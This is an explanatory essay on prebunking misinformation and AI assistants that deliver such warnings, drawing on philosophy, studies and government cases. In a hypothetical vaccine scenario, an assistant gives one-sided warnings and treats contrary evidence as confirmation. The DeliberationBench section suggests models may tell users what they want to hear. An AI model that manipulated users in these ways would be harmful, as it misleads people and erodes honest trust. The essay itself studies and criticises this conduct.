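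She attributes the failure to a data void, where reliable information on a subject does not yet exist and anyone can fill the gap. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about earlier Russian claims, finding that chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation reflected gaps in the available information rather than deliberate manipulation of the models. Governments do, however, have ways to influence what models say.

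Prebunks have to work in the same conditions. The health agency can supply the missing information from its test results, but an assistant without such facts would be guessing. In Texas, the systems treated a false accusation as true. An assistant instructed to warn people about election smears could easily make the opposite mistake and dismiss a true accusation before anyone had confirmed it.

### Wrong warnings per million conversations

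Suppose an assistant gives one warning in each conversation, and 1% of its warnings are about true claims. In a million conversations, it would wrongly warn 10,000 people.

That rate is an assumption, since tests that use only false stories can't measure it. Costello and colleagues measured errors within an argument. When GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories with instructions to be accurate, 4% of its checkable claims were false. If an assistant's warnings were wrong that often, a million conversations with one warning each would produce 40,000 wrong warnings.

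Each of those conversations contained about 12 checkable claims, so the expected number of false statements is much larger:

1,000,000 × 12 × 0.04 = 480,000

If the errors fell at random, about 39% of conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.96¹² ≈ 0.39). Errors probably cluster in difficult conversations, which would lower that share. Many errors would also be harmless, like the wrong percentage in the article about voter fraud. A newer model should make fewer mistakes, but the operator's aims also matter. At the rates Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for the most persuasive settings, a million conversations would contain about 6.6 million inaccurate claims.

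People also make mistakes, and a nurse may be wrong more than 1% of the time, but nurses do not all make the same mistake. If a million people each ask a different nurse about the vaccine rumour, and each nurse has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 10,000 people will get a wrong answer, and the number will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300. If they all ask one assistant that gives everyone the same answer and also has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average is still 10,000, but the assistant will mislead either nobody or all one million.

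Second opinions also stop catching errors. Someone who asked three of these nurses and went with the majority would be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000, while someone who asked the assistant three times would still be wrong 1 time in 100. If they checked with a neighbour who had used the same assistant, the matching answer would look like confirmation.

Real cases fall between these extremes. Nurses read the same official guidance and so share some errors. A chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. But switching to another company's product may help less than people expect. Google's and Microsoft's systems both repeated the accusation in Texas on the same morning.

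A shared error is at least easier to fix at its source. After NPR sent Microsoft the searches that had produced faulty summaries, those searches stopped producing summaries. One such change protects everyone who asks later, whereas a health service would have to correct its nurses one by one. But the change doesn't help people who have already received the wrong answer and have no reason to ask again. To reach them, the agency would need a record of who had received which warning, and it would have to tell them that its warning was false.

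## Where honest warning becomes manipulation

A wrong warning is harder to correct than most errors, because it also lowers the credibility of whoever tries to correct it. People who expect a report to be misleading give it less weight, even if it is true. Philosophers have studied this effect in political argument and in cults, and their work helps distinguish an honest prebunk from a manipulative one.

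### Discrediting evidence in advance

*Evidential Preemption* (Begby, 2021) gave that name to the practice of making a claim and dismissing in advance the contrary evidence that listeners will later meet. *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer, 2024) quotes one of Begby's examples, from the American broadcaster Bill O'Reilly. In 2015 O'Reilly said that wages had fallen under President Obama. He said Obama would blame the recession he had inherited, but that the real causes were machines replacing workers and the high cost of doing business. Viewers who later heard Obama's explanation had already heard O'Reilly dismiss it without arguing that it was false.

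Begby thinks listeners can be rational to accept a speaker's dismissal of opposing evidence. Anyone who accepts a speaker's word also accepts that the speaker has weighed the evidence properly. It would be odd to trust a doctor's diagnosis while doubting that the doctor had considered the obvious alternatives. So if listeners have good reason to believe the claim, they also have good reason to accept the dismissal that comes with it. Begby calls the exploitative use of this trust "epistemic grooming". He also sees honest uses, since a warning can guide people who lack the time or knowledge to assess complicated evidence themselves.

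Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes epistemic bubbles, whose members have not heard the other side, from echo chambers, whose members have learned to distrust everyone outside. Hearing the other side may change minds in a bubble, but in an echo chamber it does little good and can make things worse. Echo chambers depend on preemption, which Nguyen illustrates with an imagined cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control all outsiders, and that outsiders will deny it. When they do, the leader's prediction has come true, and the followers have a reason to trust the leader more.

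Something similar happened with Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child trafficking ring in an American pizza restaurant. One believer went in with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Other believers decided that he was a paid actor.

The cult leader's lesson has the same parts as a prebunk. The leader forewarns the followers, gives them a weak version of the outsiders' claim and explains why it is wrong. Nguyen, following Begby, calls the result a kind of "epistemic inoculation".

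A warning's form alone therefore cannot show that it is manipulative. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis during their rise in Germany would have been wise to distrust most people and expect them to attack true beliefs. This attitude would have resembled a cult member's, but the distrust would have been deserved.

### How much weight a warning removes

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a vaccine has a certain side effect, and then sees a report of it. If the side effect is real, the user had an 80% chance of seeing such a report. If it is not, the chance was 10%. The report is therefore eight times likelier if the side effect is real. The user starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and multiplies them by eight:

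0.25 × (0.8 ÷ 0.1) = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%.

Now suppose that an assistant the user trusts had warned that such reports would circulate anyway, because activists were inventing them. The user might then put the chance of seeing a report, even without a real side effect, at 60% instead of 10%:

0.25 × (0.8 ÷ 0.6) = 0.33

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%. The same report would otherwise have made the user think the side effect was likely, but now it hardly matters.

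| | No warning | Trusted warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing a report if the side effect is real | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of seeing a report if it is not | 10% | 60% |
| Belief after one report | 67% | 25% |
| Independent reports needed to take belief past 50% | 1 | 5 |

The user reasons correctly in both cases. If activists are inventing reports at that rate, 25% is the right answer, and a user without the warning would have been too quick to believe the report. If the agency was wrong about the activists and the true figure is still 10%, about two in three reports like this one are accurate, but users who heard the warning think the chance is one in four. They would need five independent reports before they concluded that the side effect was more likely real than not.

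Later events may not expose the mistake either. The agency predicted that reports of the side effect would appear, and they will appear if activists invent them, but also if the side effect is real. A user who trusts the agency more because its prediction came true makes the same error as the cult leader's followers.

### Whether a bare warning should change anything

Butzer agrees that preemption often works on audiences but denies that it gives them additional reasons for belief. A speaker who says that others disagree gives evidence against their own claim. If a stranger says it is 2 p.m. and adds that other people may say 4 p.m., the sensible response is to trust the stranger less.

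Begby replies that nobody has a motive to mislead others about the time, whereas people can easily see why a political opponent might. Butzer therefore gives a political case, in which a passer-by says that the US Supreme Court was wrong to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, its earlier ruling on abortion, and warns that others will defend the decision. If a second passer-by then defends it, the listener has no reason to dismiss the second or to believe the first more firmly. If a professor of constitutional law gave the same warning, the listener might be justified in ignoring opinions heard in a bar. But the professor's expertise would justify that without the warning, and the warning would be no reason to ignore an equally expert colleague.

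On this view, a warning affects only the timing of listeners' response to a disagreement. They should lower their confidence as soon as they learn that the disagreement exists, so they have nothing left to adjust when they encounter it directly. Begby's strongest case against this is a listener who trusts one speaker, Smith, and knows nothing about another, Jones. Smith's warning that Jones is unreliable then seems to give the listener a reason to distrust Jones. Butzer replies that even a stranger's word is some evidence, and the listener should take it into account as soon as Smith mentions it.

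The vaccine figures are consistent with Butzer's view. If the assistant says only that reports of a side effect are coming, a user who believes it learns that the reports exist but not why. The user's belief should rise to 67% immediately and stay there when a report arrives. It should end at 25% only if the user has reason to think false reports are common, such as evidence that activists are writing them or well-founded trust in the agency when it says so.

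But Butzer's argument is about how people should reason, and it does little to protect people who trust a source too much. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) suggests that AI may make this problem worse. Because AI systems perform well in many fields, users may assume that a system has already considered their own reasons, and so set those reasons aside more completely than they would for a human expert. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it gives agencies a reason to show their evidence. An agency with good evidence loses little by including it in the warning, and without it users have only their trust to rely on.

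### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. Brown (2025), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, surveys the main accounts. Several describe it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Others focus on exploiting a weakness, for example by tricking people into a mistake or pressuring them with shame. Brown adds that people can also manipulate others by giving them a misleading selection of reasons.

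A prebunk that includes a refutation at least partly engages reasoning, but its opening warning might bypass it. Brown imagines a leaflet that asks smokers to picture their families watching them die and lists the school meals that the health service could buy if it spent less on smokers. These are real reasons to quit, but readers may wrongly conclude that any savings would go to school meals, and they don't learn how large their own risk is. Brown accepts that an emotional appeal sometimes makes beliefs more accurate by making a real danger vivid. But a mass message will frighten some people too much and others too little.

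A speaker can exploit a weakness just as effectively with statistics. In one of Brown's examples, a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. The first figure is relative to a person's existing risk, while the second is absolute, so the benefit looks 250 times as large as the harm. If 2 in 100 people like the patient would otherwise have a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk from 2% to 1.5%. The benefit is then 0.5 percentage points, which is five times the harm. The drug may still be worth taking, but the choice is much closer than the original figures suggest.

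Leaving things out is harder to detect. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, uses the term "rational manipulation" for cases that meet five conditions:

1. One person is trying to persuade another of a claim.
2. The persuader sincerely believes the claim and thinks the evidence supports it.
3. The persuader knows a true fact that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
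4. The persuader deliberately leaves that fact out, because it might mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

If an agency believed a vaccine was safe but kept quiet about three unexplained illnesses after vaccination because it thought the public would overreact, it would meet all five, even if everything it published was true.

Breakey objects that the listener never agreed to have contrary evidence hidden, loses the chance to weigh it, and has less control over any decision based on the resulting belief. The belief is also fragile, because the evidence may come out later and leave the listener feeling cheated. And the persuader may be wrong, but by hiding the evidence will not hear from the person who could have explained what it meant.

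Breakey accepts that a speaker with limited time or space can leave out weaker arguments without manipulating anyone. This excuse weakens in long or repeated exchanges, so it applies much better to a poster than to an assistant, which can answer any number of follow-up questions.

Brown's main objection is to persuasion that looks like information. She defines persuading as selecting reasons in order to produce a particular belief or action, and informing as selecting what recipients would find relevant given their own values, which can include a recommendation. A poster that shames drunk drivers is open about its purpose. Readers expect balance from a leaflet in calm, scientific language, so Brown calls it "sneaky" if it tells only one side. An AI assistant that answers health questions with figures and a neutral tone creates the same expectation, probably more strongly, because the user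 has asked it a question.

Neither Brown nor Breakey rules out exceptions in an emergency. Brown thinks exceptions are most plausible when people's choices could seriously harm others, which could include refusing a vaccine during an epidemic. But an agency that decides for itself when this exception applies will be tempted to use it often. Breakey also warns that a state that sets out to suppress false claims can end up suppressing true claims that might mislead people, and then true claims that are politically inconvenient.

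### The defence that prebunking teaches a skill

Defenders of prebunking reply that it gives people more control over their beliefs. *Prebunking*, a guide from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), says that prebunking focuses less on where a narrative comes from than on the techniques behind it, so that people can recognise those techniques elsewhere. The Instagram field study *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* offers some support, since viewers in the study were better at naming emotional manipulation.

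Breakey discusses a standard, proposed by the philosopher David Godden, that fits this defence well. Under this standard, anyone who interferes with another person's thinking for that person's benefit should leave them able to understand and endorse the interference later. A good lesson on false dichotomies meets the standard because viewers can see why the reasoning is fallacious, and they can use the lesson against the government that paid for the video.

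The defence is weaker if the skill does not help people find the truth, and Pennycook and colleagues' video did not help them do so without an accuracy prompt. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that detect manipulation by chatbots, adds that most of the evidence on prebunking comes from static media. It is unclear whether people can use the skill in a conversation where helpful and manipulative replies alternate, as they might with a badly designed assistant.

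Issue-based prebunks need a different defence because they mostly teach specific facts, such as that a vaccine is normally cloudy, rather than a general skill. Facts also help people run their own lives, but only if they are correct and the agency has not chosen them to mislead.

### Six tests on a side-effect rumour

These arguments suggest six tests for a prebunk, which a hypothetical case can illustrate. Suppose a health agency is offering a new flu vaccine, and posts start to claim that it inflames young men's hearts, that thousands have died and that officials are hiding it. The agency has followed 10,000 vaccinated young men and found no heart inflammation, and death records show no increase. Its AI assistant tells users that they will soon see posts about heart damage, that the posts come from activists who profit from fear, and that the vaccine is safe. Six months later, researchers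 establish that the vaccine does cause heart inflammation in about 1 in 20,000 young men, nearly all of whom recover. The rumour was right that the vaccine can affect the heart but wrong about the deaths and the cover-up.

#### Does the agency know that the claim is false?

It knew that thousands of young men had not died. It did not know that the vaccine never harmed the heart. If the true risk is 1 in 20,000, a group of 10,000 will contain no cases about 61% of the time:

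(1 − 1/20,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.61

A common rule of thumb is that when a study finds no cases, researchers can be 95% confident only that the risk is below three divided by the number of people studied. For a study of 10,000 people, that limit is 3 in 10,000, which is six times the real risk. The agency could have refuted the claim about deaths and left the question about the heart open.

Joshi's *The Censor's Burden* gives a reason to set this standard high. A researcher whose study finds that one thing causes another may be justified in believing it, but not in ignoring the next study. Dismissing evidence that has not yet arrived takes more justification than holding a belief. Joshi is writing about censorship, and a prebunk does not stop anyone from speaking, so an agency need not meet quite as high a standard. But besides stating a belief, a prebunk affects how people will treat later evidence.

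#### Does the message give reasons, or only discredit the speakers?

The assistant gave no reasons and instead attacked the motives of the people making the claim, so a cardiologist who had seen two real cases would have faced the same suspicion as an activist who had invented some. If the assistant had said that the agency found no cases among 10,000 young men, users could have judged how strong the evidence was and known what kind of evidence should change their minds.

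#### Would the lesson apply equally to the government's own claims?

The assistant told users to distrust people who profit from fear. It did not suggest similar caution about the vaccine's manufacturer, which profits from sales, or about an agency with a vaccination target. A fairer lesson would be to distrust health claims that give no figures. That would apply to many of the rumours, but also to the agency's statement that the vaccine is safe.

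Users can hold every source to the same standards and still trust some more than others. An agency that publishes its data and corrects its errors deserves more trust than an anonymous account. But users should be able to apply the prebunking lesson to the agency too, and find that it falls short. In an echo chamber, members distrust people simply for being outsiders, so insiders pass the test however they behave.

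#### Does the agency disclose its aim?

The agency wanted more young men to have the vaccine, but its assistant presented the message as neutral information. Breakey's "sunlight test" is whether a method would still work if the audience understood it. Many users would have accepted an open statement that the agency wanted people to get vaccinated. But the method would not have worked if the agency had also said it was leaving out the limits of its data because they might put people off. Agencies should therefore disclose how they select evidence as well as their goals.

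Disclosure alone offers little protection, since labelling the sponsored books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment hardly reduced how often people chose them.

#### Does the agency measure discernment, or agreement and trust?

If the agency had counted how many users rejected the heart claim and how many trusted the agency, the warning would have looked like a success for six months. Trust in an institution can rise whether or not the institution deserves it, which is also a problem with using confidence in elections as a trial outcome.

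The agency could have measured discernment by asking users about both the false claim that thousands had died and the true claim that the study was too small to rule out a rare side effect. A user who concluded that the agency could not yet rule out rare heart problems would have understood the evidence correctly, but the agency would count that user as a failure if it measured only agreement.

#### Can people contest the warning?

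Suppose the cardiologist tells the assistant about the two cases. If the assistant replies that the agency had expected such reports, it is treating evidence against the warning as support for it, as the cult leader does. It should instead pass the cases to the vaccine safety team and tell the cardiologist how to reach an independent body. Joshi notes that people may have evidence that a censor lacks, and they may also have evidence that an agency issuing a warning lacks.

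A warning delivered in private conversations is harder to contest, because critics cannot answer a message they never see. A misleading poster soon attracts public objections, but an assistant could repeat the same message to a million people before any outside expert noticed. The agency would have to publish its warnings and the instructions given to the assistant so that critics could check them.

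A better warning would have told users that some posts claim the vaccine has killed thousands of young men, but that death records show no increase. It would have said that the agency had found no heart inflammation among 10,000 vaccinated young men, too few to rule out a rare risk, and that anyone with chest pain should see a doctor and report it. The later discovery would not have contradicted any of this. But some users would have remembered only the possible risk and refused the vaccine.

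The tests also distinguish error from manipulation. An agency that shares its evidence and invites correction, but overestimates how much its study can prove, has made an honest mistake. The original warning would have been manipulative even if the whole rumour had been false, because it gave people no honest way to find that out.

### Comparing an assistant with public deliberation

These tests apply to one message at a time, but an assistant that talks to millions of people can also shift public opinion through many small influences, none of which looks improper alone. *The ethics of fighting disinformation* (Kovic and Rauchfleisch, 2023) warns that attempts to counter disinformation can damage the public deliberation they are meant to protect. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to compare a model's overall influence with the effects of public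 deliberation.

Their standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers ask a representative sample of citizens for their views on some policies. The participants read balanced briefings, discuss the policies in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, then answer the original questions again. The change in their average answers indicates how the wider public might think if it had the time and information. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change minds.

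Hewitt and colleagues used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, voting, energy and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of them discussed a poll topic with the model, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. They compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll.

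The changes tended to go in the same direction, both for the political proposals and for those about chatbots. The researchers found no such pattern among people who had talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed a poll topic said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others.

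But the conversations did not bring people closer together. In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale of 0 to 10. After the conversations with models, it had grown by 0.03, effectively no change. Individual opinions also spread out slightly, although the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, which a stranger with opposing views would be less likely to do, but they did not test this explanation.

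The benchmark has other limits. Whoever chooses what goes into the briefings can't be completely neutral. All the participants were American. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll. A model might also move people away from the poll result because it had better information, and it would be wrong to penalise it for that.

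The benchmark's most serious limit for judging manipulation is that it compares people's final opinions, not how they reached them. A model could move opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll by flattering users or hiding inconvenient facts. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to match the polls, but they see a large difference from the polls as a reason to investigate.

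A health agency could not use the benchmark on a new rumour, because no poll would exist. It could borrow the method by giving a small representative panel evidence from both the agency and its critics, and comparing the panel's conclusions with those of people who had used the assistant. In the side-effect case, a panel that questioned an independent statistician would probably have learned that 10,000 people were too few to rule out a rare risk. If the assistant's users had been far more certain than the panel that the vaccine could not affect the heart, the agency would have had reason to examine its warning months before the researchers reported their findings.

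## What happened when governments did the prebunking

Real governments have issued warnings like the one from the invented health agency, some about a foreign enemy and others about their own conduct. The public's reaction depended partly on who gave the warning, and one large experiment tested this directly.

### Putting an official name on the message

*Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* (Bruns, Dessart and colleagues, 2024) describes an October 2022 experiment with 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Each person read a news-style article making a false claim, for example that the planet had not warmed since 1998 or that the COVID-19 vaccine did not work. Some first read a technique-based prebunk, which described common misleading strategies such as blaming everything on a hidden villain. Others read a debunk afterwards, which taught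 the same lesson and also corrected the claim. About half of these messages named the European Commission, the EU's executive body, as the source, and the rest named no source. A control group read about financial decisions instead of a prebunk or debunk.

All four versions lowered agreement with the false claim, made the article seem less credible, and made people less likely to say they would share it approvingly. The table shows the last of these effects in percentage points, compared with the control group.

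| | No source named | European Commission named |
|---|---|---|
| Prebunk | −5.8 | −4.4 |
| Debunk | −9.2 | −7.1 |

Naming the Commission made no significant difference overall on any outcome, so hiding its name would probably do little to make an agency's message more persuasive.

Although the average does not show it, a debunk with the Commission's name lowered the article's credibility more than an anonymous one among people who trusted the EU, and less among people with little trust in it. Bruns and colleagues found no such difference for prebunks. However, they asked about trust only at the end, and people who had read a debunk reported more trust in the EU than the control group, so the messages may have changed the trust levels used to group people. When the team analysed each country separately, the difference between high-trust and low-trust readers of debunks was significant only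 in Greece.

People were also more suspicious of prebunks than of debunks. About 32% of those who read a prebunk agreed that it was meant to manipulate them, compared with 26% of those who read a debunk. That may be because the prebunk warned about tricks in general and gave no facts about the claim that followed.

The experiment included no true articles, so it cannot show whether the messages helped people tell true articles from false ones. Four of its eight authors also worked for the Commission. Most importantly for a government, none of the false claims were about the Commission itself, and people who trust what it says about the climate might not trust what it says about its own spending.

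### Warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

From November 2021, the American and British governments publicly described Russia's preparations to attack Ukraine. Nina Jankowicz, who studies information warfare, has called this technique "prebunking", according to an article in the Kiowa County Press. When President Putin said that Russian troops were gathering for exercises with Belarus, American officials revealed that blood supplies were arriving at the troops' camps and asked why an exercise would need blood.

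Outsiders could check some of the evidence, especially satellite images. But *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) describes most of the other public releases as "highly sanitised" statements, which gave conclusions without the intelligence behind them.

On 22 January 2022, the UK government's *Kremlin plan to install pro-Russian leadership in Ukraine exposed* named the former Ukrainian MP Yevhen Murayev as a possible leader of a puppet government. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Foreign Office declined to provide evidence. Murayev ridiculed the claim. He pointed out that Russia had barred him as a security threat and frozen his father's assets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *British government warns of a Russian plot to install pro-Kremlin leader* (2022).

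On 3 February 2022, the State Department warned that Russia might film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. Its spokesman, Ned Price, said the video would show staged explosions and corpses (U.S. State Department, *State Department Press Briefing*, 2022). Associated Press reporter Matt Lee asked for evidence. Price replied that he had just delivered it and offered Lee a transcript of the briefing (Axios, *AP reporter confronts Biden spokesperson over Russia allegations*, 2022).

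Lee said this was "Alex Jones territory", after the American conspiracy broadcaster. Price then suggested that people who doubted the American and British governments could find comfort in Russian information (Michigan Public, 2022). Price later apologised. The Kremlin's spokesman used the exchange to advise people not to take anyone's word on such matters, especially the State Department's (The Moscow Times, 2022).

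The Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American group that tracks foreign interference, defended the warning, arguing that Russia had fabricated evidence before and would find it harder to use a video people already expected. It also conceded that Price had explained the warning badly and been needlessly hostile to the press.

Russia invaded on 24 February, so the main warning, which many people had doubted, was right. But the invasion did not prove that Murayev had been a candidate or that anyone had planned the video. American officials had said beforehand that they might be proved wrong, and hoped to be, because exposing Putin's plans might stop him, according to a later article in The Moscow Times (2022). That is a respectable reason to issue a warning, but it makes the warning hard to test, because if no video appears, officials can say they prevented it and critics can say it never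 existed.

The disclosures did not prevent the war. Their main purpose, according to Huminski (2023), was to convince allies that the threat was real, and they were more successful at that. Dylan and Maguire think the disclosures pressured hesitant governments such as Germany's and made Russia's excuses for invading less believable. France remained unconvinced almost until the invasion. Its own analysts thought Russia was bluffing, and the Americans and British could not share their sources. The head of French military intelligence later lost his job.

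Many doubters also remembered 2003, when the American secretary of state told the United Nations there was proof of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. There were no such weapons, and nearly two decades later the memory of that claim still made it harder for people to believe an accurate warning.

### Election rumours and two games in the United States

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, launched a web page called "Rumor Control" in October 2020, shortly before the presidential election. Each entry set a rumour beside the facts and linked to evidence. One warned that vote totals could change for days after the election as officials counted the remaining ballots, and that this would not mean anyone had tampered with the count. This entry was a textbook issue-based prebunk because it explained an ordinary process before anyone could present it as fraud.

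The totals did change, and President Trump said the election had been stolen. CISA joined state and local officials in calling the election the most secure in American history. Trump fired the agency's director, Chris Krebs, on 17 November and called his statement on the election's security "highly inaccurate". Two days later, Georgia finished counting about five million ballots by hand and confirmed that Trump had lost the state.

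The page was accurate and supported by evidence, but that did not protect it or the people behind it. Republicans in Congress later accused CISA of helping to censor conservatives by passing reports of false posts to social media companies. Its defenders replied that the companies made their own decisions and that voters needed correct information from the people who understood election systems. After Trump returned to office in 2025, CISA put on leave staff who had worked on election misinformation, and Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs. The page is now offline.

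Linegar and colleagues found in a chatbot trial that official election facts could still persuade people in both parties. CISA's problem was that its facts contradicted the president, who controlled the agency.

The State Department tried a less direct approach, using games that don't require the government to rule on real political claims. Its Global Engagement Center, which Congress had told to counter foreign propaganda, helped pay for *Harmony Square* (2020) and *Cat Park* (2022). Players of *Harmony Square* set the residents of a peaceful neighbourhood against one another, while players of *Cat Park* use misleading posts to stop a park for cats from being built.

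This did not save the office either. Conservatives were angry that it had given money to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that rated several right-wing American news sites as risky for advertisers. Two such sites and the state of Texas sued. Supporters of the office said closing it would leave Russian and Chinese propaganda unanswered, but Congress did not renew its mandate and the office closed in December 2024. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the small office that had replaced it, accusing it of silencing Americans.

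The games were a minor part of the dispute, but what happened to them suggests that a funder's reputation can hurt a technique-based prebunk even when the prebunk doesn't take sides.

### India's fact-checking unit

India's government has run a fact-checking service, PIB Fact Check, since 2019. Anyone can send it a claim, but it checks only those about the national government, and it publishes its verdicts on social media. PIB Fact Check (2026) reports that it received 275,638 queries between April 2020 and July 2026 and rejected 196,379 of them, about 71%, as outside its remit. Many people evidently wanted help with claims about other subjects.

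The government caused a constitutional dispute when it tried to give the service's verdicts legal force. In April 2023, it amended the rules for social media companies to let an official unit label information about the "business of the Central Government" as "fake, false or misleading". A platform that took no action on such content could lose its "safe harbour", the protection from legal liability for what its users post. Bawa (2026), in *'Important Issue' : Supreme Court Agrees To Hear Union's Challenge*, reports that platforms would have had to remove the content or add a disclaimer.

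The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and others challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. In January 2024 the two judges hearing the case disagreed. Gupta (2024) sets out their reasons side by side in *Judgment Matrix of Kunal Kamra*.

Justice Gokhale would have kept the rule. She thought "fake", "false" and "misleading" had clear ordinary meanings, that the rule spared satire and opinion, and that anyone whose post the unit wrongly flagged could go to court. She saw no reason to presume that officials would be biased just because the government had appointed them, although she accepted that the petitioners' fears were not frivolous.

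Justice Patel thought the rule made the government a judge in its own cause. He also objected that the rule covered a statement online but not the same statement in a newspaper. He expected platforms to remove lawful posts, such as jokes about a minister, because they had little reason to risk their legal protection for one user's post.

On 20 March 2024, before a third judge had settled the matter, the government named PIB Fact Check as the official unit. The Supreme Court of India (2024) suspended that decision the next day. In September, the third judge, Justice Chandurkar, sided with Patel. He wrote in the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra vs Union of India* (2024) that the state has no duty to ensure that citizens receive only information that its own unit has not found false. He also rejected Gokhale's main safeguard, because being able to challenge the unit in court later did not make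 it fair to let the aggrieved party decide first.

The case is still before the Supreme Court, which agreed in March 2026 to hear the government's appeal but refused to reinstate the rule in the meantime. The government's lawyer said the government did not intend to suppress humour, satire or criticism, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*. The chief justice called false content online dangerous but said any regulation would need clear safeguards. Kamra has since challenged Sahyog, a government portal for sending takedown notices to platforms. Benwal (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* that the High Court adjourned that case in September 2026 without setting a new date.

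PIB Fact Check still publishes verdicts, but nobody has to follow them. The judges who struck down the rule objected to the government's power to make platforms act on those verdicts, which is different from the government stating its side of a story.

### Russia's imitation of fact-checking

As the invasion of Ukraine began, a Russian project called "War on Fakes" appeared on Telegram and soon had a website in several languages. Its posts put a claim marked as fake above a reply marked as true, much as CISA's page had done. Russian ministries and embassies shared them.

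In April 2022, after Russian troops withdrew from the Ukrainian town of Bucha, the project used the format of a fact-check to discredit true reports of a massacre, telling readers that images of dead civilians in the streets were staged. Satellite photographs showed bodies lying there weeks earlier, while Russian forces still held the town.

Russia also made accusations in advance. According to Dylan and Maguire, it falsely claimed before the invasion that American mercenaries were bringing chemical weapons into eastern Ukraine. Anyone who believed this would have been ready to blame Ukraine for a chemical attack, whoever carried it out. The American warning about a fake video had the same structure, since each government said the other side was preparing an atrocity and would lie about who was responsible.

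A reader needed outside evidence to tell which of the two statements was honest. Commercial satellites and independent investigators could confirm the build-up of Russian troops that made the American warning plausible, while outside evidence contradicted Russia's account of Bucha. Price's refusal to give evidence did more damage than his bad temper because he was asking the public to accept the warning on trust, just as Russia asked people to accept its own.

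### A government's AI fact-checker

Malaysia has one of the best-documented examples of a government using AI to answer rumours. On 28 January 2025, its communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, launched Aifa, a chatbot that people can use to check messages they have received, ideally before forwarding them. It is available on WhatsApp and the official fact-checking site Sebenarnya.my, and the country's internet regulator runs it, according to Bernama's *Sebenarnya.my Chatbot AIFA Launched To Combat Fake News* (2025). It works in English, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. Because Aifa only answers questions, it mostly debunks rumours for the person asking, but its answer can prebunk a rumour for anyone who hears the answer first.

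About a month after Aifa launched, the regulator said the fact-checker was handling an average of 2,140 messages a day, according to The Star's *MCMC AI fact-checker gets 57,000 queries since Jan launch* (2025). This shows demand, but not whether the answers were right or helped anyone judge the next rumour. An opinion article in Free Malaysia Today (2025) praised the project but noted that the government could at best count users, queries and verified claims. It argued that the real test would be credibility, since any pro-government bias would probably go viral.

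The Centre for Independent Journalism, a Malaysian press freedom group, asked the government to define "disinformation" clearly so that it could not use the Aifa chatbot to control public debate (Free Malaysia Today, *CIJ wants ‘disinformation’ to be clearly defined for Aifa chatbot*, 2025).

The minister's example showed why a definition mattered. According to The Star's *Chatbot to combat fake news* (2025), he cited a recent story that the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, was leaving his party, Umno. Zafrul did leave four months later. The story may still have been false when it circulated, but it was a rumour about politicians' intentions, which official sources have reasons to deny and a chatbot that relies on those sources cannot check. A verdict of "false" could have misled anyone who took it to mean that Zafrul would stay, whereas an answer that reported only what he had said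 so far would have remained accurate whatever he did later.

In August 2025, the Malaysian government shut down a separate chatbot on its MyGOV service after it gave nonsensical answers. SoyaCincau (2025), a Malaysian technology site, found that the chatbot named the wrong people as ministers and described the top civil servant at the digital ministry as a famous Filipino actor and model. These errors are easier to spot than errors about new rumours. Full Fact put claims of that kind to leading AI models over five months and found 39 major errors, including some answers that called a fake council poster official.

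Malaysiakini's *MCMC to enhance AI fact-check chatbot with new data for better accuracy* reports that Aifa's regulator responded to concerns about accuracy by promising more data and sources. More official sources would help with questions about benefit payments or flood warnings, but much less with a rumour that officials were hiding something.

### National defence or policing of opinion

People who see these programmes as national defence argue that staying silent can do harm. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014 using soldiers without insignia, American intelligence officials would not let the White House reveal what they knew. Dylan and Maguire think that poor sharing of intelligence made the divisions within NATO worse. They also group public warnings about disinformation with travel advice, terrorism threat levels and cyber attack alerts. Governments use these to tell people about dangers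 they could not easily discover for themselves, and few people consider a terrorism alert censorship.

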